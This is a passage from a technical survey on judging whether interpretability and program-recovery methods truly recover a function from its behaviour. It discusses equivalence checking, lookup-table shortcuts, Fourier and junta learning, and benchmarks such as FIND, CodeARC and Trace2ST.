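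Deciding whether a circuit can ever output 1 is the *satisfiability problem*, the standard example of a problem that is hard in the worst case. Checking equivalence is at least as hard, because a circuit never outputs 1 exactly when it is equivalent to the constant 0. A fast method for checking equivalence would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly, and with it every problem in the large class called NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Canonical forms don't help, because they are easy to compare but can take exponential time to compute. In practice, solvers handle many large circuits quickly, so an equivalence check is still worth trying.

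One can also prove equivalence up to a certain size. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He et al., 2025) does this for queries in SQL, the standard database language. Its tool searches for a database on which two queries give different results. If the search finishes without finding one, this proves that no such database exists with at most K rows per table. For example, queries for all IDs above 1 and all IDs above 2 differ on a table with a single row, whose ID is 2. *SpotIt* regraded ten systems that translate questions into SQL, which the official benchmark had tested on one fixed database. Their reported accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%, and their ranking changed substantially.

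However, when a system's query differed from the answer key, the key was often wrong. One question asked for patients with an abnormal test result, but the human-written query in the key failed to exclude a normal value, and all ten systems' queries differed from it. Recovery benchmarks can avoid this problem by using the running system as the key, because its outputs, including any mistakes, are by definition what the description should match.

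For trained networks, Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on how often their models return the largest number. This amounts to a guaranteed score for the description "it returns the largest of the four numbers". Averaged over the 151 models, the results included:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check the model's main pathways separately | 95.3% | 2^25 |
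| Use a fuller account of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2^21 |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they use worst-case assumptions for the parts of the network that they leave unexplained. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows almost 800,000 wrong sequences, so it wouldn't exclude a rare special input either. But once someone has worked out how to construct that proof, running it takes about as many operations as running the model on four sequences, while random tests would need about 60 sequences to support the same figure at 95% confidence. The proof also gives certainty, and it provides some evidence about the mechanism, since Gross and colleagues found that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

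Even agreement on every input is not, by itself, evidence about mechanism. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary networks with models made of logic gates on completing truth tables. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, but only around 10% of the ordinary networks' hidden units took just two values, as a logic gate's output must.

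### The copied table

A method that can query the whole domain can pass every test described so far without explaining anything, by recording all the outputs and returning them as a table.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, study methods that rate how much each word of a text contributed to a prediction. They argue that if a score measures the quality of an explanation, one can search directly for the explanation with the highest score. Their search found explanations that beat the established methods on the target score without obvious signs of cheating. But each explanation was only one number per word, which left little room for a copy of the model. If a description can be any length, the same search can end at a lookup table of the function's inputs and outputs.

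White-box methods face a version of this problem too. Huang and colleagues prove that a GPT-2-style transformer can be translated exactly into their dialect of RASP if its normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones. But the resulting program grows exponentially with the network's depth, and it is the same network in another notation. They therefore prune parts that have little effect and, where possible, replace learned matrices with library operations such as "select positions where the two tokens are equal". This often produced short programs that matched the model when the model still worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it didn't succeed on models that failed on longer inputs.

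### What each remedy favours

A limit on length is the obvious remedy, but it may not exclude the table on small domains. In the three-bit example, the table's eight outputs are 00010100, which is shorter than Program A. On larger domains, a limit favours functions that happen to be short in the chosen language. A library like that of Huang and colleagues has the same effect, since a function looks simple if the library contains the right operation.

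Some functions also have no short description in any language. The table of a 20-bit function takes 1,048,576 bits. There are so few shorter strings of bits that fewer than one function in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. For nearly all functions, then, the table is about as good as any exact description can be, and a limit would fail every correct answer. (The functions that people want to recover are presumably not typical.)

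Another remedy is to *score error and length together*, for instance by adding the error rate to a fixed penalty per bit. This tends to favour descriptions that omit rare exceptions. Suppose a short rule describes a function of 20 input bits correctly on every input but one. Naming the exception takes 20 bits and reduces the error rate by 1/2^20, so it improves the score only if the penalty per bit is below 1/(20 × 2^20). At that level, the total penalty for the complete table of 2^20 bits is only 1/20, the same as for a 5% error rate. So a penalty low enough to keep the exception hardly discourages copying the whole table.

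If the grader can check the whole domain, it is better to require an exact description and then compare lengths. The rule with its exception takes 20 bits more than the rule alone, while the table takes over a million. Otherwise, the grader can report error and length separately. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes this view of the proofs of Gross and colleagues, holding that a good explanation improves the best available trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. This avoids having to decide how to weigh error against length, but it often doesn't show which of two descriptions is better.

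Graders can also *hold out inputs*, giving the method only part of the table and testing its predictions for the rest. A plain copy then gives no output for the missing rows, but a copy with a default answer can still do well. If the held-out row of the three-bit example is 111, a table that outputs 0 for any missing row gets it right, while (x1 OR x2) AND x3 gets it wrong. Holding out more rows makes such luck less likely. The test still favours functions that are easy to guess from examples, and methods whose guesses resemble the designers' choices. A white-box method can also still pass by copying the network.

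Finally, a grader can *test whether a reader can use the description* by giving someone the description and some new inputs, then checking whether they predict the system's outputs. A million-row table would fail if the reader had limited time and no search tool. This test fits the definition of Barbiero and colleagues, which treats a function as interpretable only relative to a particular user. Zhou and Shah likewise argue for judging explanations by whether they demonstrably help with some further task.

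Such tests are slow with human readers. Showing that a reader's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row, and Thurnherr and Riesen say that a person can need several minutes to work out what a RASP program of only 5 to 12 lines does. A language model reads much faster, and the FIND benchmark uses one to judge some of its descriptions.

Any reader will find familiar functions easier to predict, and may fill gaps in a description from memory. CodeARC gives an idea of the size of this effect. o3-mini recovered 59.5% of the hidden functions when they kept their original names, such as `is_palindrome`, and 52.7% when every function was called `solution`. All the other models also did better with the original names. A reader who sees "checks for palindromes" might likewise predict the right outputs even if the rest of the description is wrong. Replacing the names before the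 test would prevent this, but would penalise a description for using the word that best explains the function.

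## What can a test on lookup tables show?

A lookup table with inputs named x1 to x20 gives a method no hints beyond the function's outputs, unlike a function with a name such as `is_palindrome`. It also avoids most of the problems with answer keys. A grader can check a description against every row, and white-box access reveals nothing more than querying the whole domain would. The table has no intermediate values, so Program A and Program B are equally correct answers for the table of the three-bit example, (x1 XOR x2) AND x3.

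Success on lookup tables is weak evidence that a method works on trained networks, but the test isolates how the method derives a description from outputs and what it assumes in doing so.

### What six rows leave open

Suppose a method sees every row of the three-bit example except 110 and 111. Each missing output can be 0 or 1, so four functions fit the data:

| Output at 110 | Output at 111 | Function | Terms in the polynomial mod 2 | Variables in the shortest OR of ANDs |
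|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (x1 XOR x2) AND x3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | (x1 OR x2) AND x3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | exactly two bits are 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | at least two bits are 1 | 3 | 6 |

All four rules are natural, and which one a method returns depends on the kind of rule it is biased toward. A method biased toward polynomials with few terms returns the right function. One biased toward short ORs of ANDs returns (x1 OR x2) AND x3, and one biased toward rules that treat all inputs alike returns one of the two counting rules.

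Some tools have such a preference by design. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) uses Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic. Espresso treats missing rows as "don't-cares", meaning it can give them either output to shorten the formula. The shortest formula for these six rows is (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x3), so a perfect simplifier would get 111 wrong.

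Averaged over the four functions, every method gets one of the two missing rows right, whatever it predicts. A method can beat that average only if its assumptions happen to match the functions the designers chose. These assumptions can matter far more on larger tables, where 10,000 known rows of a 20-bit function still leave 2^1,038,576 possible functions. A benchmark with partial tables should therefore state what kind of function it draws from, or let the method choose its queries.

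### Searching for large Fourier coefficients

*Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1993) presents the best-known way to find structure in a function by querying it, an algorithm that finds the function's large Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient measures how closely the output follows the parity of some set of inputs.

We can estimate one coefficient by querying random inputs and counting how often the output matches the corresponding parity. But a function of n inputs has 2^n coefficients, too many to estimate one by one when n is large. The algorithm instead estimates the total *weight* of a group of coefficients, where a coefficient's weight is its square. If we write the outputs 0 and 1 as +1 and −1, all the weights add to 1. When a group's weight is too small for the group to contain a large coefficient, the algorithm drops the group.

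In the version that Rubinfeld and Peng (2026) give in *Lecture 18*, θ is the size of the smallest coefficient we want to find, and the steps are:

1. Start with one group that contains every set of inputs.
2. Split each remaining group into the sets without the next input and the sets with it.
3. Estimate the weight of each new group, and drop the group if the estimate is below 3θ²/4.
4. After the last input, each remaining group contains a single set. Estimate its coefficient and keep it if it is at least 3θ/4 in size.

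With high probability, this finds every coefficient of size θ or more and returns none smaller than θ/2.

Here is a run on the three-bit example with θ = 1/2, so the cutoff for a group is 3/16. The weights are exact, to keep the example simple:

| Split on | Group | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | sets without x1 | 1/2 | keep |
| x1 | sets with x1 | 1/2 | keep |
| x2 | neither x1 nor x2 | 1/2 | keep |
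| x2 | x2 but not x1 | 0 | drop |
| x2 | x1 but not x2 | 0 | drop |
| x2 | both x1 and x2 | 1/2 | keep |
| x3 | empty set, {3}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} | 1/4 each | keep all four |

The four coefficients are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, and they determine the function completely. The search ruled out the other four without estimating any of them separately.

To estimate a group's weight, the algorithm uses pairs of queries. For the group with both x1 and x2, it picks a random value for x3 and two random settings of x1 and x2. It then multiplies together the two outputs and the parity of x1 and x2 in each setting. For example, if x3 is 1 and the settings are 00 and 01, the queries are 001 and 011. The outputs are +1 and −1, as are the parities, so the product of all four numbers is 1. The product is always 1 when x3 is 1, because the output then equals the parity. When x3 is 0, the output is constant and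 the products average to 0. The overall average is 1/2, which is the group's weight.

On three bits this is unnecessary, since eight queries reveal the whole table, but it saves queries when there are more inputs. Because the weights sum to 1, at most 1/θ² groups can have weight θ² or more at any stage, so Rubinfeld and Peng count on the order of n/θ² groups in total. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) puts the number of queries at O(n log(n/δ)) times a polynomial in 1/θ, where δ is the chance of failure.

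The polynomial matters in practice. These are rough upper limits for a 5% chance of failure, using a standard bound on sampling error and the same queries for all groups at a stage:

| Inputs | θ | Queries | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 190,000 | 1 million |
| 20 | 1/4 | 3.6 million | 1 million |
| 100 | 1/2 | 1.1 million | 10^30 |
| 100 | 1/4 | 20 million | 10^30 |

For a 20-bit function with moderately small coefficients, then, it may be cheaper to read the whole table.

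The algorithm must be able to choose its queries. Rubinfeld and Peng note that nobody knows how to find the large coefficients efficiently from uniformly random examples alone. The algorithm also measures everything over uniformly random inputs, and it is useful only if a few large coefficients account for most of the function. Small decision trees meet this last condition because the absolute values of their coefficients add up to no more than the number of leaves, as Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz explain in *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* (2010). Not every short OR of ANDs has such a bound. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) relies on the same kind of concentration when it applies a closely related search, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, to representations in neural networks.

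A function can be simple and still violate the assumption. The function x1x2 + x3x4 + … + x19x20 (mod 2) has only ten terms, but each of its million Fourier coefficients has size 1/1024. With θ = 1/2, the algorithm has four groups of weight 1/4 after two splits. After three, it has eight groups of weight 1/8, so it drops them all and returns nothing rather than a wrong answer. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) extends the search to polynomials of degree two, which include this one.

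The algorithm's answer is more misleading for the AND of 20 bits. This function's only large coefficient belongs to the empty set, so the algorithm returns a constant function, which is wrong on one row out of about a million.

### Functions that depend on few inputs

A function is a *k-junta* if it depends on at most k of its inputs. Adding 97 inputs that don't affect the output to the three-bit example gives a 3-junta with 100 inputs. Its table has 2^100 rows, but a method that can query the function needs to look up very few rows.

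The method queries random inputs and soon finds two that give different outputs. It changes half of the bits on which they differ in one input, then queries the result. The new output must differ from one of the original two, so the method keeps the new input and that original, which differ in about half as many bits. After at most seven rounds, the pair differs in a single bit, and the function must depend on that bit. The method then holds this bit fixed and varies the others to look for the next one. Once it has found all three, it needs eight more queries to fill in the table.

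This can fail when a bit affects the output for only a small fraction of inputs. The AND of ten bits is 1 for only one input in 1,024, so a method that tries random inputs and stops too early will report that the function is constant.

Random examples make the problem much harder. A simple method goes through every set of k inputs and rejects a set if two examples agree on all of its inputs but have different outputs. With 100 inputs there are 161,700 sets of three, which is manageable, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. *Learning DNF Formulas* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) gives the running time of this search as roughly n^k, where n is the number of inputs, and describes a much more complicated method that takes about n^(0.704k). It lists finding a substantially faster method as an open problem, with a cash prize. XOR is one reason for the difficulty. If the output is the XOR of ten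 inputs, knowing any nine of them doesn't help predict it.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios try to avoid the full search by estimating each input's influence. Their method, MACCHIATO, selects a few influential inputs, averages over the others, and uses Espresso to find a small formula. It then XORs that formula with its result so far and repeats this on the remaining errors. Its theoretical guarantee requires the influential inputs to stand out from the rest at each stage. The inputs in the three-bit example all have the same influence, so a version limited to two inputs per stage would have no basis for choosing among them.

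MACCHIATO estimates influence from pairs of examples that differ in a single bit. With 10,000 random examples of a 20-bit function, we can expect about 48 such pairs for each input bit. With 30 bits, we can expect only one or two pairs across all the input bits, which isn't enough to rank them. In tests on random juntas, MACCHIATO did better than ordinary networks of the same depth and width in several settings with little data, but worse in others.

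Before using a method like this, one can check whether the function is close to a junta. *Junta-Correlation is Testable* (2019) gives a test that distinguishes functions close to some k-junta from functions far from every k′-junta, where k′ is larger than k and on the order of k² for a fixed gap between "close" and "far". The number of queries does not depend on how many inputs the function has.

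### Random tables as a control

The tables so far have each contained a pattern to find. It is also worth testing a method on a table whose outputs come from coin flips, because the right answer is then almost certainly that no short rule exists.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949, by counting, that most functions have no short circuit (here a circuit of logic gates, not a part of a neural network). Suppose a circuit has s gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 possible gates of this kind, and each gate takes its inputs from the n variables or from other gates. This gives:

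```
circuits with s gates     <= (16 * (n + s)^2)^s
functions of n input bits  = 2^(2^n)
```

For n = 20 inputs and s = 30,000 gates, there are fewer than 2^1,012,500 circuits but 2^1,048,576 functions. So fewer than one function in 2^36,000 has a circuit with 30,000 gates or fewer. Every function has some circuit, since one can write an OR with a separate AND for each row where the output is 1, but this circuit just copies the table.

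If a method returns a short, supposedly exact rule for a random 20-bit table, it has invented the rule. A short approximate rule barely beats guessing, because there are only 2^100 rules of 100 bits, and it is very unlikely that any of them matches a given random table on more than about 50.6% of its rows.

The argument works only for reasonably large tables. With three inputs there are only 256 functions, all of them fairly simple, and filling in the table by coin flips produces the three-bit example once in 256 tries on average. With five inputs, the same counting argument shows only that at least three quarters of functions need more than three gates.

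Random tables are most informative when the method sees only some of their rows. Suppose a method looks for ten inputs that explain 200 random examples from a random 20-bit table. There are 184,756 sets of ten inputs, and on average about 11 of them will fit all 200 examples. A method that reports one of these sets has mistaken noise for a junta. Its predictions on the remaining rows will be right about half the time, so a grader who checks them will notice the error. If a method scores well above half on unseen rows of a random table, something is wrong with the test, such as a leak of the answers.

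If the real tables contain mostly 0s, it is better to make the control tables by shuffling the real outputs than by flipping coins. Coin flips would make the control harder than the real task just because always answering 0 would no longer score well.

A table isn't necessarily random just because a method finds no rule in it. O'Donnell (2021) describes a simple check, which is to flip one random bit of a random input and see whether the output changes. For a random function, it changes half the time. For functions with small circuits of only a few layers, it rarely changes when there are many input bits. But the output of the three-bit example also changes half the time. Cryptographers design *pseudorandom functions*, short programs whose outputs no efficient algorithm should be able to distinguish from coin flips.

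### Recovering the table and recovering the formula

Li and colleagues recently tested whether networks built to resemble logic formulas can learn a complete truth table. They generated formulas, computed each formula's table, and trained their logic-gate model on every row. It reproduced 97.1% of the tables exactly, while ordinary networks of various sizes reproduced 98.7% to 99.9%. Because the models had seen all the rows, these figures measure how well training can fit a table, not how well a model fills in missing rows.

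Exact recovery is a much stricter standard than accuracy per row. While developing the model, Li and colleagues compared three ways of replacing logic gates with smooth functions during training:

| Smooth version of the gates | Rows correct | Tables exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernels | 99.1% | 87.2% |
| Bump functions | 98.7% | 84.8% |
| Multilinear functions | 95.5% | 56.9% |

The scores come from the trained model's own predictions. Li and colleagues extracted a formula afterwards by taking the most likely gate and connections at each point, so 97.1% isn't necessarily the share of formulas that are correct. The extracted formulas averaged 9.8 symbols, compared with 11.8 for the formulas that generated the tables, which is unsurprising because nobody had simplified the original formulas.

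Exact recovery can fail even for very simple formulas. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) trains networks whose weights end up as whole numbers, so a logic formula can be read directly from them. It tests three training methods on tables from two formulas, each with three variables. On "x1, and if x3 then x6", the best method recovered the function exactly in one of ten trials. On "if x4 then x6, and if x6 then x2", it succeeded in five of ten, while another method returned a constant 0 every time. The tables contained all the information needed, so the failures came from the training.

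The same study shows how easily an approximate formula can be mistaken for an exact one. MONK-3 is a standard test problem with a published rule for classifying 432 imaginary robots. Leandro's network learned a formula that amounts to "the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue". It was right on 97.2% of the robots, and Leandro attributes the 12 errors to noise in the labels. But the published rule also accepts any robot with a green jacket and a sword, and exactly 12 such robots have octagonal bodies. MONK-3's designers added noise only to the training examples, so the 12 errors come from the missing part of the rule.

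*Can Large Language Models Adequately Perform Symbolic Reasoning Over Time Series?* (2025) makes a similar mistake when it presents a language model's Boolean rules as an example of functional equivalence. The rules looked very different from the correct ones but still scored 0.671 on F1, a measure of accuracy. A perfect score is 1, so the rules aren't equivalent to the correct ones.

The gap between fitting a function and finding its formula is also large for functions of real numbers, where no complete table exists. *Func-JEPA* (2026) reports that the formula-finding program PySR fitted 64 samples of each function accurately but recovered the exact formula for only 3% of the noise-free functions. *MorphingNet* (2026) reports a much higher rate, 96 out of 104, on formulas built from operations in the method's own library. In five of the eight failures, the method used tanh where the original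 formula had an exponential, with errors of at most 0.002%.

Another 34 formulas used functions that weren't in the library, so the method couldn't express them. It instead returned formulas of 8 to 13 operations, with errors below one in a million. A grader who allowed errors of that size would have accepted all of them.

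## How well can programs be recovered from their behaviour?

A grader can check a 20-bit table row by row, but a program may accept inputs of any length. It may also keep a *state*, a memory of earlier inputs that affects later outputs, and it may contain branches that ordinary inputs never reach. This small program has all of these features. It reads a stream of bit triples and computes the three-bit example, (x1 XOR x2) AND x3, until x3 has been 1 a thousand times:

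```
count = 0
for each triple (x1, x2, x3) in the stream:
    if x3 == 1: count = count + 1
    if count < 1000: output (x1 XOR x2) AND x3
    else: output 0
```

Suppose a tester restarts the program a million times and feeds it 500 random triples each time. The count never gets past 500, so every output agrees with Program A. Program A correctly describes the program on streams of up to 999 triples, so only a longer stream can expose the difference.

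### What examples cannot identify

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives examples one at a time and revises its guess after each. The learner *identifies a function in the limit* if its guess eventually becomes a correct program and never changes again. Gold proved that no single algorithm can do this for every function computed by a program that always halts (recalled in Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026, *Differentiable Exact Learning*). The result still holds if the learner chooses its own queries.

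To see why, take any learner and build a function that defeats it:

1. Answer 0 to everything until the learner's current guess is a program that returns 0 on some input not yet used.
2. Define the function to be 1 on that input, which makes the guess wrong.
3. Give the first undefined input the output 0, so that no input is left out, and return to step 1.

Step 1 always ends, because if the answers stayed 0 forever, the function would be 0 on all but finitely many inputs. Such a function is easy to compute, so a successful learner would have to settle on it and predict 0 on unused inputs. The construction therefore makes the learner wrong infinitely often, on a function that a program can compute by simulating the learner.

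The theorem is less discouraging in practice than it sounds. If the learner has a list of programs that all halt, and the target is on it, the learner can always return the first program that fits the examples so far. Every wrong program ahead of the target eventually fails on some example, so the learner eventually reaches the target, though it cannot confirm that it has. Putting a time limit on each run produces such a list, because a program that runs too long returns an error. But reaching the target may take far more examples than anyone can collect.

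A program is also easier to recover when the learner sees more than inputs and outputs. Papazov and Flammarion proved in 2025 that a learner can identify any computable function in the limit if it observes every symbol a machine reads and writes and every move the machine makes, even if the machine's internal state is hidden. In newer work, Papazov and colleagues trained small networks on 25 such traces of binary addition of numbers with at most three digits, and in tests the networks correctly added 5,000-digit numbers. These traces contain part of the mechanism, so two programs that compute the same function can produce different traces.

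### Choosing what to ask

A learner without traces needs some assumption about which programs are likely. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses a language model for this, which proposes programs with probabilities. The method groups together all programs that give the same outputs on a fixed sample of inputs, so it makes no difference how a program is written. It then queries the input in the sample whose answer it expects to be most informative and discards the groups whose output was wrong, repeating this until one group has more than half of the remaining probability.

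If the right group starts with probability p, at most 1/2, and every answer is sure to provide at least g bits of information, then:

```
number of queries <= floor( (1/g) * log2( 1/(2p) ) ) + 1
```

In the previous section's three-bit example, six rows leave four possible functions. If each has probability 1/4, each answer provides one bit, and the formula gives two queries, which is the number the method needs. But if the language model gives (x1 OR x2) AND x3 a probability of 0.6, the method returns that function without making any queries, even if it is wrong.

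On CodeARC, the benchmark of hidden Python functions, Chan and Cotterell's method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than an agent that relied on the language model alone, and it used up to 10.5 fewer examples. But it draws all its queries from a sample of inputs, so it cannot discover a branch that none of those inputs reaches.

### FIND: functions in a black box

The benchmark closest to the question of this section is Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*. They built 2,275 functions that resemble things researchers have found inside neural networks:

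| Type | Number | Example | Possible complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1,000 | a·x + b | noise, random values on an interval, two functions combined |
| Strings | 1,000 | "apple" becomes "elppa" | several operations in a row |
| Concepts | 200 | how strongly a word relates to road transport | two concepts at once |
| Facts | 75 | country to capital | "undefined" for countries in Asia |

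Ordinary code computes most of the number and string functions, though small trained networks approximate some of the number functions. The language model Vicuna computes the functions involving concepts and facts by following a hidden instruction.

The method under test, which FIND calls an interpreter, has only black-box access to the function. In the main experiments, the interpreter is a language model. It runs a command with inputs it chooses, observes the outputs, and repeats this until it is ready to write a description. For numeric and string functions, it also writes code.

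One of the number functions is a smooth step:

```
f(x) = -4.5 * tanh( (2*pi/5.9) * (x - 5.7) ) + 5.2
```

It stays near 9.7 on the left, drops around x = 5.7, and stays near 0.7 on the right. GPT-4 first tried −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129, and found that the function was still about 9.7 at 0 but 0.7 at 128. After six more values it queried every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, so GPT-4 had all the information it needed to locate the drop. Its final program was:

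```
if x <= -6:       return 9.7
elif x <= 0:      return 9.7 - 9 * ((x + 6)/6)**2
else:             return 0.7
```

This puts the drop between −6 and 0. At x = 0 the program returns 0.7, although GPT-4 had seen an output of 9.7 there in its first round of queries.

FIND scores numeric functions by the average squared error divided by the average squared output, for x between −128 and 128, and counts anything below 0.1 as a success. Calculating this for GPT-4's program gives about 0.04, so a description that puts the drop in the wrong place would pass, because the error affects only a small part of the range.

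### Which scores depend only on behaviour?

The code scores compare input-output behaviour. For strings, the interpreter's program must give exactly the same output as the function on each of ten test inputs, and how either program works does not affect the score.

For text, a second language model acts as judge. It reads the interpreter's description and three input–output pairs, one from the function and two from other functions of the same type, and picks the pair that best fits the description. For concepts, it gets only three words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". There are ten rounds, and random guessing would be right in about a third of them. This method also tests a description against examples of behaviour, but the designers' wording has some influence because Schwettmann and colleagues trained the judge on descriptions that GPT-4 wrote after reading the functions' code. Human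 judges gave similar scores on a sample of concepts and facts.

FIND also tried having GPT-4 compare the interpreter's description directly with the correct one. GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same, so FIND uses the test with three pairs instead. As a result, none of its main scores compares the interpreter's answer directly with the correct description.

These were the results when the interpreters chose all their own inputs:

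| Interpreter | Numbers (code) | Strings (code) | Strings (text) | Concepts (text) | Facts (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Llama-2 often made up outputs without running the function. All three models are from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between GPT-4's two string scores is still instructive because the functions are the same and the text test is much more forgiving.

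Missing an exception is especially unlikely to lower an interpreter's score on the text test. Interpreters almost never noticed that a fact function returned "undefined" for some region, yet they scored slightly higher on these functions than on the ones without exceptions. Suppose the description is "maps countries to capitals" and the three pairs are Peru with "undefined" and two gemstones with their colours. A sensible judge picks the Peru pair because Peru is the only country, even though the description gets its output wrong.

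For concepts and facts, the real function also differs from the intended one. Vicuna followed the fact rules 91.2% of the time. Its average output for words related to hiking was only 0.38, while for the concept "art" even unrelated words averaged 0.46. An interpreter that described these outputs accurately would be right about the function, but its answer would differ from the designers' one-word label.

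GPT-4's score on concepts rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it received ten words as starting inputs, two of them related to the concept. Without them, it tended to try words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. The starting words also gave away part of the answer.

### Equal formulas written differently

Recovering FIND's number functions is a form of *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits numerical data. The formulas x(x + 1) and x² + x are equal for every x, so a benchmark that compares formulas as text would reject a correct answer.

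Comparing values avoids this, but with any tolerance, formulas that are merely close also pass. FIND's tolerance is loose enough that the constant 10 passes for a sine wave that moves 3 units either side of 10, with a score of about 0.04. A stricter tolerance reduces the problem but does not remove it, as *MorphingNet*'s near-exact substitutes showed.

Algebra software can prove that two formulas are equal by simplifying their difference to zero, but a failure to simplify does not prove that they differ. Daniel Richardson showed in 1968 that no algorithm can decide equality for all formulas built from common operations such as sines, exponentials and absolute values. A benchmark should report errors in value separately from proofs of equality and state how it treats constants, because 2.0001x may be a rounded version of the right answer or a different function.

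### Newer models

*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark in the style of FIND. An agent receives two examples of a hidden Python function, makes queries, and describes the function in words. The test set has 741 functions, all with uninformative names.

Each description gets two scores. For the first, a language model rates it from 1 to 5 against a reference description, so the score depends on what the reference's author chose to mention. For the second, another model turns the description into code, which Ashok and colleagues run on test inputs. This score depends on behaviour, but also on how well the second model writes code. That model's code matched only 73% of the outputs on average even when it was given the reference descriptions, so a low score doesn't always mean that the agent misunderstood the function.

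The best model, Claude-4-Opus, got a rating of 2 or lower on more than 45% of the functions. Most models did about as well with only the two initial examples as when they could make queries. Among the three strongest models' failures, 49% came from too little exploration and 43% from accepting a hypothesis that contradicted outputs the agent had already seen, as GPT-4 did with the smooth step. Claude-4-Opus, for instance, saw a function return False for "ABC" and still concluded that the function checks for an uppercase letter.

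Stronger models have come out since, and the difficulty depends heavily on the functions. On 80 simpler programs from an earlier benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro got a perfect rating 87.5% of the time.

Sometimes a learner can't choose inputs directly. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 75 hidden programs that play games such as poker. The learner watches a program play and can write opponents that steer it into revealing situations. The score measures how far the recovered program's moves are from the hidden program's, so betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small error. GPT-5, the best of twelve models, reduced this distance by an average of 72% relative to a simple starting program, and the weakest model reduced it by 34%. No model recovered more than 7 of the 75 programs near-perfectly. Writing opponents lowered DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance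 from 0.26 to 0.20, but lowered GPT-5's only from 0.16 to 0.15.

Whole applications are even harder to recover. In *SWE-Recreation* (2026), agents try to rebuild real websites and mobile apps just by using them. The best of five systems scored 0.530 out of 1 and fully reproduced fewer than one requirement in four.

### Recovering industrial controllers

*Trace2ST* is a good test of state and rare branches, because industrial controllers have many timers, counters and fault conditions. Each recording covers 4,000 *scans*, the cycles in which a controller reads its inputs, runs its program once and sets its outputs. A language model writes a program from a summary of the recording, and a driver runs that program on the recorded inputs. If the outputs differ from the recorded ones, the model receives some of the mismatches and can revise the program, with at most three checks in total.

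For 43 of 47 programs, the result matched the recording exactly. The following table gives the average share of scans on which every output was right, alongside two methods that don't use a language model:

| Test | Table | Automaton | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recording itself | 0.838 | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| New random inputs | 0.379 | 0.397 | 0.941 |
| Probes aimed at rare behaviour | 0.310 | 0.336 | 0.832 |

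*Trace2ST* does not define the table method, but it is presumably a lookup from the current inputs to their most frequent outputs. That would explain why the method fails even on the recording, since the same inputs can require different outputs depending on the state.

The automaton method starts with the recorded sequences and repeatedly merges states that the data cannot distinguish. The resulting automaton has memory but no direct way to represent elapsed time, so at ten scans per second, a three-second timer becomes a chain of 30 states. One automaton had 5,512 states. The language model can write the same timer in one line. This was a textbook version of the automaton method, and one designed for timers might do much better.

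Some programs that seemed correct on the original recording failed under the probes. One recovered pulse generator matched every scan of the recording but only 13% of the scans under the probes. A follow-up experiment tested whether missing evidence was the cause by giving fresh agents one probe recording in addition to the original for the 31 programs with imperfect probe scores. On a second set of probes, average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.98, and the number of programs with perfect agreement rose from 1 to 20. With the same extra evidence, the automaton method reached an agreement of only 0.44.

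Missing evidence is probably the main reason programs failed in the first round, but there was no comparison group of fresh agents without the extra recording. Some of the gain may come from starting again, because three of the failed programs came from the session that developed the pipeline, and fresh agents solved all three in the repeatability check. The second probes used the same design as the first, with different random inputs, so any branch that this design never reaches would still be hidden.

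The agents do not seem to have relied on memory of the public programs. When ten programs were secretly replaced with altered versions under their original names, the recovered programs agreed with the altered versions on 98% of scans and with the originals on 41%.

Some of the programs came with rules, 275 in total, that their authors said should always hold. The original programs broke two of them. In one case, an operator could lower a capacity limit below the number of items already counted. A faithful recovery has to reproduce that mistake, so a grader who relied on the authors' rules would mark a correct recovery as wrong.

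### When a program that does nothing fits

*Checked Program Recovery from Execution Video* (Si and Zhang, 2026) recovers programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners, from videos of them running. In the extreme case of missing evidence, nothing happens in the video. If a character moves only while someone holds down a key, and nobody does, the video shows a still picture, which an empty program reproduces perfectly.

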